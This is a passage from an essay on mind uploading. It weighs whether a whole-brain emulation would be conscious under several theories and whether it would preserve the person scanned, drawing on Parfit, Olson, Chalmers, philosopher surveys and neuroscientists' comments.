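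The theory has some support from human brains. It can explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness despite having more neurons than the cortex. It also predicts that the brain's response to a magnetic pulse will become simpler when people lose consciousness, and experiments have found this in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. But a sleeping brain also does different things from a waking one, so these results are compatible with functionalism too. To test the two theories against each other directly, researchers would need to change the hardware without changing anything it does, and then somehow find out whether the experience had changed.

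Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, objects to IIT with a thought experiment about Tononi. Tiny robots secretly replace Tononi's neurons and their connections, one by one, with software on an external computer. The resulting "Twin Tononi" goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. If IIT is right, the twin is not conscious. But the original Tononi has never measured his own Φ, and his certainty that he is conscious comes from the same chain of causes as his twin's. Shanahan sees no reason, on IIT's own terms, to trust one man's claim to be conscious and not the other's.

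Shanahan then supposes that someone offers Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while running as software, with the memory erased before his biological brain takes over again. If IIT is right, Tononi would feel nothing and should accept. Shanahan doubts that anyone would. He is probably right, but even someone who was 90% sure of IIT could sensibly refuse a one-in-ten risk of torture.

Kanai and Ma question why the analysis should start from transistors. If experience can exist at more than one scale in the same machine, an emulation might be conscious at the scale of its simulated neurons, whether or not it is conscious at the scale of its transistors. IIT rules out experience at more than one scale by assuming that it exists only at the scale where Φ is highest.

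Under IIT, however, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021).

### Does it have to be alive?

Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks of the brain as constantly predicting its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the main purpose of predicting them is to keep things like blood pressure within the range the body needs to survive. In his view, emotions come from this process, and perhaps so does a basic feeling of being alive.

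Even single cells constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, which computers don't do. Seth therefore doubts that anyone can draw a line in the brain between the software and the material that runs it. This is partly a doubt about scale separation, which a sufficiently detailed model might overcome. But he also argues that even an exact simulation would be sure to be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which many people assume but nobody has shown. He doesn't claim to have disproved that assumption, and he allows that life based on something other than carbon might be conscious.

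It is harder to see why staying alive should produce experience instead of just supporting a brain that has it. Patients can be awake and talking while machines do the work of their lungs and kidneys, so consciousness doesn't require a body that regulates itself unaided. The remaining candidate is the self-maintenance of cells, but its link to experience is much more speculative. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Kanai and Ma point out that if the body matters, an emulation can include a simulated one. But if metabolism itself matters, a simulated body isn't enough, because simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive.

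### What a builder would have to do

Each view would require a different kind of emulation.

| View | Is accurate software enough? | Hardware | Body | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes | Anything that can run it | A simulated one, if the body is part of the pattern | Probably neurons, or finer if finer detail affects what the brain does |
| Searle | No | A machine with the same causal powers as a brain | Giving the program a robot body doesn't help | Unknown, since nobody knows which properties give the brain its powers |
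| Integrated information theory | No | Physical parts that affect one another much as neurons do | Not needed | Whatever scale gives the hardware its highest Φ |
| Seth | Probably not | Something alive, or much closer to it | One that really maintains itself | Possibly down to the metabolism of each cell |

Preserving and scanning the brain would be worthwhile on the first and third views, because the same connectome could guide either a program or a brain-like machine. The machine would be far harder to build than the program. It might need a physical connection for each of 100 trillion synapses, and it couldn't use one processor to do the work of many neurons. If Seth is right, even that machine might feel nothing, and the builder might have to grow something like living tissue.

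An emulation could start on an ordinary computer and move to brain-like hardware later. If IIT is right, the emulation might become conscious for the first time during the move, but it would remember its earlier days as if it had been conscious all along.

### Asking the emulation

Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question. If a woman would have said "Of course I am," a faithful copy of her will say the same on any of these views. Her answer would have come from a chain of events in her brain, and an accurate emulation reproduces that chain whether or not it feels anything.

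As with the walking fly, the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the answer is almost no evidence either way. More elaborate answers are no better as evidence, because the emulation would describe the taste of coffee as she did, and if she used to wonder how matter could feel anything, it would wonder too. It should also pass a simulated version of the magnetic-pulse test, since its simulated neurons would respond as hers did.

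Carrying out Chalmers's experiment with the switch would run into the same problem. He predicts that he would report no change in colour and become even more convinced of his view. His opponents could predict the same report without accepting his view.

An unexpected answer would be more useful. If the emulation said that everything looked grey or that it no longer felt anything, the model would probably have a fault, such as a missing neuromodulator. That would be a good reason to stop the emulation and fix the model, but it wouldn't show that the emulation was unconscious.

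### What six neuroscientists think

In 2026, the McGovern Institute asked six of its researchers about uploading. Five of them work in two laboratories, so their opinions can't be treated as a poll of the field.

Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Catherine Liang says emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on the brain's functional organisation, though she regards that condition as an assumption. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could transfer consciousness because, unlike digestion and disease, the way experience feels doesn't seem reducible to simpler processes, but he doesn't rule it out.

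Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a highly detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but says no theory of consciousness is complete enough for us to trust any measurement of it. Even a theory that worked for human brains might not work for machines. She also doubts that she would be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer, because she considers her body as much a part of her as her thoughts.

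Davy Deng has noticed that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole-brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. Jeffrey Brown says researchers don't agree on how accurate a model would have to be. He worries that people could give up their health or control over their own lives to build a digital model that isn't really them.

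## Whether emulation would save a person from death

Suppose a scan captures everything important about a woman's brain, and the emulation built from it is conscious, remembers her life, and believes that it is her. She may still be dead, and the emulation may be a new person with her memories.

Whether emulation would save a person from death depends partly on what "the same person" means. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains the ambiguity with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball painted red looks different but is still the same ball. An accurate emulation would be exactly like the person scanned, but that person would survive only if the emulation actually were them. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if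 someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

### Four cases

Call the woman Ruth. Her chances may depend on the procedure.

1. **Destructive scan.** Technicians preserve her brain, cut it up to scan it, and run one emulation.
2. **Harmless scan.** An imaginary machine records her brain without damaging it. Ruth gets up from the chair, and an emulation of her wakes up in a computer.
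3. **Gradual replacement.** As in Chalmers's thought experiment about consciousness, devices take over from her neurons one at a time, until a computer does all the work of her brain.
4. **Double copy.** The scan destroys her brain, and technicians start two emulations from the same file.

Only the destructive scan and the double copy could come from the methods researchers are developing now. The other two are useful mainly for testing theories.

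### What has to continue

Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that people are material things, most likely organisms. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as human bodies largely do, but not all at once. Moving it therefore requires moving at least some of its matter. A scan moves only information, so it cannot move a person, just as a telegraph cannot send a dog. A human organism was also once a microscopic embryo, which is not true of any computer. If Olson is right, a destructive scan kills Ruth, however good the emulation is.

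The main alternative is that a person continues through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character in which earlier mental states cause later ones. An example in Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* makes this view attractive. Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed, that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease, and that surgeons could graft his head onto his twin's healthy body. If a person is simply a body, the man who wakes up is the twin, who wrongly believes he is Parfit, and that is hard to accept. But the example is much weaker against the view that a person is a brain, because Parfit's brain is transplanted along with his head. In an emulation, no part of Ruth's brain would go into the computer.

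The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a third theory in 1981, the closest-continuer view. Under this view, Ruth is whichever later being continues her most closely, provided that it is close enough and no other being continues her equally closely. Slors (2004) notes in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* that this rules out one person splitting into two.

Supporters of branching identity think a person can split. An article from Carboncopies defends this view for scans that leave the brain unharmed, arguing that the original stream of consciousness would divide and continue in both the brain and the emulation.

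Parfit thinks all these theories give identity too much importance. In his view, the psychological links themselves matter most, whether or not they make the later person Ruth.

| Theory | Destructive scan | Harmless scan | Gradual replacement | Double copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are organisms | Ruth dies | Ruth is the woman in the chair | Ruth doesn't move into the computer | Ruth dies |
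| Psychological continuity, with a rule against branching | Ruth survives | Strictly, Ruth ceases to exist | Ruth survives | Ruth ceases to exist |
| Closest continuer | Ruth survives | Ruth is the woman in the chair | Ruth survives | A tie, so Ruth ceases to exist |
| Branching identity | Ruth survives | Ruth survives as both | Ruth survives | Ruth survives as both |
| Identity is not what matters | About as good as survival | The emulation isn't Ruth, but if she then dies, she loses little | About as good as survival | Neither is Ruth, but she loses little |

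In the strangest entry, a harmless scan ends Ruth's existence. Both the woman in the chair and the emulation are psychologically continuous with her, and the view includes a rule that nobody can continue as two people. Supporters can avoid this result by adding that Ruth continues as the one with the original body. Olson objects that this makes the body decisive here, although they claim that Ruth could survive without it in other cases.

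### The original who is still there

Chalmers uses the harmless scan to argue for pessimism. Suppose technicians scanned him yesterday, so that there are now two of him, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally keeps Dave's house and friends, and most people would say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is someone new. The argument then takes two premises:

1. After a harmless scan, the emulation is not Dave.
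2. If it is not Dave after a harmless scan, it is not Dave after a destructive one.

It follows that a destructive scan kills him. The second premise is plausible because the emulation could be the same data running on the same computer in both cases. It is hard to see how destroying a brain in one room could turn a program in another room into Dave. Nozick's theory implies that it can, but this makes a person's survival depend on what happens to something else.

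Parfit imagines someone in BioDave's position who regularly travels to Mars by a machine that destroys his body and builds an exact replica there. One day a new model leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, which will fail within days. His replica talks to him over a video link and promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit admits that this consoles him only a little.

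He nevertheless concludes that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. He sees no good evidence for a soul or any other special ingredient that persists through life. In his view, being the same person tomorrow is just a matter of physical and psychological continuity, and he is psychologically continuous with his replica. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, concedes that he would find this hard to believe in that situation.

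He also distinguishes two reasons for wanting to go on living. One is to finish our work and protect our families, which a replica can do for us. The other is dread of pain and death. Parfit's argument relieves this dread less than it first appears to, because if being destroyed and copied is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and copied. Parfit found that believing this made him less concerned about his own future. That may be a comfort, but it is not what people hope for when they pay to have their brains preserved.

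Olson imagines that kidnappers are about to scan him harmlessly and then torture either him or the emulation, and they let him choose which. If copying preserves everything that matters, even a completely selfish person should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the emulation, and most people would probably agree. Parfit could reply that this reaction comes from the very belief he rejects, and Olson isn't very confident that his reaction is right. But the test is hard to dismiss, because he chooses before the scan, when neither future person has had any experiences that the other lacks.

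Branching identity is little comfort to the original either. If Ruth has a harmless scan and later develops terminal cancer, she is one of two branches, and her branch is about to end. The theory even suggests that someone who wants to avoid dying should choose the destructive scan, because it leaves no branch in a mortal body.

### Two emulations from one scan

The double copy causes trouble for any theory on which a single emulation would be Ruth. Call the two emulations A and B. They came from the same file in the same way, so if one is Ruth, the other should be too. But

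if Ruth = A and Ruth = B, then A = B

and A is not B, since a technician could delete A while B went on playing chess.

The usual solution is the rule against branching, under which Ruth survives if there is one emulation of her but not if there are two. Olson calls this arbitrary, because starting B has no effect on A. He also points out that Martians could be secretly scanning his brain and running the copy now. Under the rule, he would then cease to exist, and someone else with his memories would carry on in his place.

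This would be a practical problem for emulations, because any sensible data centre would keep backups. Suppose Ruth's emulation runs happily for ten years, and then someone starts the original file by mistake. It would be absurd if that killed her. Nozick's theory avoids this result because the emulation with ten more years of her life is presumably the closer continuer. The theory still gives no good answer if the technicians start two emulations from the file on the first day.

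Parfit thinks the double copy shows that identity is not what matters. In a passage that the University of Notre Dame reproduces, he notes that people have survived losing the use of one brain hemisphere. He concludes that he would survive if surgeons moved one of his hemispheres into a new body and destroyed the other. If they instead moved both hemispheres into separate bodies, each transplant, considered alone, would be a success. The result might not be him, strictly speaking, but he thinks it would be odd to call it as bad as death.

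The Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests that brain uploading may be similar to an early embryo splitting into identical twins, which happens to about one in 200 embryos. The twins are different individuals, so they can't both be the embryo they came from, yet people don't usually think of the split as a death. The comparison is limited because an embryo, unlike a person, has no plans or fears.

Another solution is to treat people as stretched out in time, with stages as their parts. On this view, there were two people all along, who shared Ruth's first 70 years as two railway lines share a track before they separate. Olson thinks this may be the best defence of uploading, because it removes the contradiction. It also has the odd result that the number of people sitting in Ruth's chair before the scan depends on what technicians do afterwards.

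Ruth may instead be something like a novel, which can exist in many copies at once. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses a similar distinction between a work and its copies to allow for branching. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, which the leading theories of identity deny. Olson replies that abstract patterns never change, whereas people fall asleep and wake up. The view also raises a moral problem, because it implies that deleting one of Ruth's two emulations does her no harm, even if that emulation begs the technician to stop.

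Olson illustrates the disagreement with two societies that own the same brain scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. Olson takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong, because an original and a copy are obviously different. For Parfit, the two societies disagree only about what to call the result. In the same way, someone who knows that half of a stereo's parts have been replaced learns nothing more about it by deciding whether it is still the same stereo.

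### One per cent at a time

Chalmers also has an argument for optimism, which starts with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work in the same way. Losing 1% of his brain tissue this way surely doesn't make him someone else, so

Dave₀ = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀

and the fully electronic Dave₁₀₀ is still Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the steps killed him. Smaller steps make that harder to believe, because eventually the replacement of a single neuron would have to be fatal, and neurons die all the time.

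Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should survive it over a few hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which amounts to a destructive scan, so he should survive that too.

Arguments made of many small steps can reach false conclusions, as one of Parfit's examples shows. He imagines surgeons replacing more and more of his cells with duplicates of Greta Garbo's. At 1% he is still himself, and at 100% there is only a copy of Garbo, although no single step seems enough to end his life. Chalmers's version is safer because Dave's psychology stays the same throughout, but this will reassure only those who already think survival depends on psychology. Someone who thinks people are organisms can say that silicon replaces Dave just as Garbo's cells replace Parfit.

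The acceleration is also open to doubt. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a brain that is still working, and Dave can stay conscious throughout. A ship naturally counts as the same ship after its owner replaces the planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement. He leans towards thinking that a person would survive a destructive scan too, but he would hesitate before having one.

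The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are more pessimistic. According to Olson, they argue that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that no material thing can have such a gap. After the scan destroys Ruth's brain, she might be nothing but data for years. Physical objects also don't jump from one place to another without passing through the space between. Corabi and Schneider think gradual replacement faces the same problems.

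The gap alone may not be fatal. Parfit describes a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. When the repairer puts it back together, it is the same watch, although on one view it didn't exist in the meantime. But the repairer uses the original parts, and an emulation of Ruth would have none of hers. Olson doesn't understand the argument that gaps are impossible. He suspects the real problem is that a thing has to cause its own continued existence. Ruth needs food and sometimes doctors, but it is mostly her own body that keeps her alive, whereas after a destructive scan, machines alone would have to keep her in existence.

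Gradual replacement needs living neurons, so it can't be used on a brain that is already in storage. Chalmers suggests that future doctors might revive a preserved brain, which would be like waking someone from a long coma, and then replace it gradually. No one can yet reverse aldehyde fixation, so people who choose it are probably relying on the destructive scan.

### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 professional philosophers answered the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*, 2020). Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4% gave some other answer.

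The question doesn't specify whether the emulation is accurate or conscious, or whether the replacement is gradual. Some who answered "death" may have meant only that the emulation would not be conscious. The same survey included a question about a teletransporter that rebuilds people from new matter, which raises the identity problem without most of the doubts about machine consciousness. Those answers were much closer, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival.

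People's answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey, 67% of philosophers who favoured a psychological theory thought the teletransporter preserved people, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological one. The 2020 figures show that anyone who treats survival as obvious disagrees with most of the people who have studied the problem but, given this split, they don't show that most philosophers have found a particular flaw in uploading.

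### A copy with parts missing

A real emulation would probably be imperfect. It might lack ten years of Ruth's memories, or have an average temper because the builders filled in missing chemistry using data from other people's brains. People survive worse changes than these, but that may not mean Ruth would survive emulation.

Amnesia seems the closest comparison. Parfit notes that most people with amnesia forget their own experiences and some facts about their lives, but remember other facts and can still speak and swim. Nobody thinks they have died. A woman with severe dementia may lose nearly all her memories and much of her character, and her children still visit her as their mother.

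These comparisons give less support than they seem to for the view that a damaged emulation would still be Ruth. The patient with dementia still has her living body and what remains of her brain, which may be why her family is sure she is still there. A damaged emulation has only its psychological links to Ruth. If those links make it Ruth, losing most of them is much more serious for the emulation than for the patient.

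Ordinary change over a lifetime is a better comparison. Suppose that each year Ruth keeps 98% of the links that tie her to her younger self, such as memories, habits and ambitions. After 50 years she has

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

of them left. At 70 she is still continuous with the woman she was at 20, because each year overlaps heavily with the next, but she has few direct links to her. By this crude measure, an emulation with 80% of the 70-year-old's links would be much closer to her than she is to her 20-year-old self.

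The causes of change matter too. Ruth may have lost an ambition because she achieved it or thought better of it, whereas an emulation would lose one because a slice tore or software inferred something incorrectly. False additions may be worse than gaps. Someone who knows she can't remember her forties can ask her friends about them, but someone with invented memories has no reason to ask.

Whether survival itself can come in degrees is less clear. Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, argues that identity is all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature. He agrees that a future pain can't be partly Ruth's, but he holds that the links come in degrees and that, in some cases between a perfect copy and a stranger, the question "Is it Ruth?" has no answer. A court might still have to choose a cutoff, for instance to decide who owns her house, but it would be making a rule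 rather than discovering a fact.

Imperfect copies could also bring back the problem of the double copy. Suppose that after Ruth's emulation has run for five years, better software recovers the missing memories of her forties from the old images. The builders could start a second emulation that has those memories but remembers nothing since the scan. Both emulations would then be candidates to be Ruth. Replacing the first with the second would restore the lost memories, but it would also delete someone with five years of new friends and experiences. Adding the memories to the running emulation would be safer, but no one knows how to do that.

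### Which losses an emulation could prevent

Death does several different kinds of harm, and even an emulation that isn't Ruth could prevent some of them.

| What death takes away | If the emulation is Ruth | If it is only a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Her own future | She gets more of it | She gets none |
| Her company | Family and friends have her back | They have someone very like her, and may still grieve |
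| Her knowledge and skills | They survive | They survive |
| Her unfinished work | She can finish it | Someone with the same intentions can finish it |

Timing weakens some of these benefits. The surveyed neuroscientists' median guess for the first human emulation was about 2125. If Ruth were preserved in 2026, her husband and children would probably be dead by then, unless they had been preserved too, and her work might be finished or forgotten. Ruth would have to be the main beneficiary, but whether she benefits depends on whether the emulation is her.

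Emulation can't help people whose brains have already decayed, which includes nearly everyone who has died. Chalmers considers whether a superintelligent AI could rebuild someone such as Einstein from writings, recordings and genetic material, and doesn't rule it out. But other written records have the same limits as chat logs, and most people in history left no records.

An emulation could also die. Someone could delete it, a fault could corrupt it, or the company running it could go bankrupt. If the chance of permanent loss were 1% a year, the emulation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Cutting the risk to 0.1% would raise this to 90%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only 37%. Keeping copies in several places would reduce the risk further, but on some theories it would then be unclear which copy was Ruth.

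If Ruth can survive as an emulation at all, she is not clearly dead while her file is stored on a disk, since someone could still run it. But she has no experiences while she is stored, and if nobody ever runs the file, she is no better off than if she had died. That could happen, because people in 2125 may not want to pay for the computer she would need.

Some people wouldn't want such a life anyway. In the 2020 survey, 45% of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41% said they wouldn't. In comments to the McGovern Institute, Alan Jasanoff asked what would give an emulated life purpose and how it would escape digital versions of suffering and death. His colleague Caitlin Lienkaemper called the project a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul and would rather people worked to protect the Earth's ecosystems.

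### Choosing before anyone knows

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey on preserved memories, argues for preservation in *The Future Loves You: How and Why We Should Abolish Death* (cited in Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*). The argument starts from the information-theoretic standard of death. If preservation keeps Ruth's memories and character, she is more like a patient in a coma than a corpse, and future technology may be able to help her. Zeleznikow-Johnston adds that many people who die would have liked more time, so society should offer them the chance to have it.

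The strongest case against relying on an emulation starts with the harmless scan. If Ruth is still in the chair afterward, making the emulation clearly hasn't moved her anywhere. A destructive scan makes the emulation in the same way but also kills her. On this view, destroying her brain doesn't move her into the computer either, and it removes the person who could have objected. Parfit replies that ordinary survival was never anything more than this. He may be right, but to accept his reply, Ruth would have to give up a belief about herself that even he found hard to stop holding.

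Ruth can't settle the matter by letting others go first. In Parfit's story, the narrator's wife has used the teletransporter many times and laughs at his nerves, but she would do so whether she was the woman he married or the latest in a series of replicas. Emulations would be just as reassuring, and Chalmers expects such reassurance to convince most people when the replacement is gradual. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) explores the idea that identity is partly a social construction. If everyone came to treat emulations as the people they were copied from, Ruth's could inherit her passport and her marriage. That would settle her legal status, but she might still be just as afraid of the scan.

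What Ruth should do depends largely on her health. Catherine Liang, another of the McGovern researchers, warns of catastrophic risks if the process only copies a person's consciousness while the original dies. A healthy woman of 40 could lose half her life to a destructive scan. If Ruth is about to die anyway, she has much less to lose. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology will ever produce an accurate, conscious emulation of her, and a 50% chance that such an emulation would be her. Preservation then gives her a 10% chance of more life, in exchange for the fee and whatever time she loses by scheduling her death.

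Losing that time may matter a great deal if she has dementia. The longer she waits, the less of her memory and character there will be to preserve. But if she is preserved early, she gives up months she would certainly have lived for a future life that may be someone else's.
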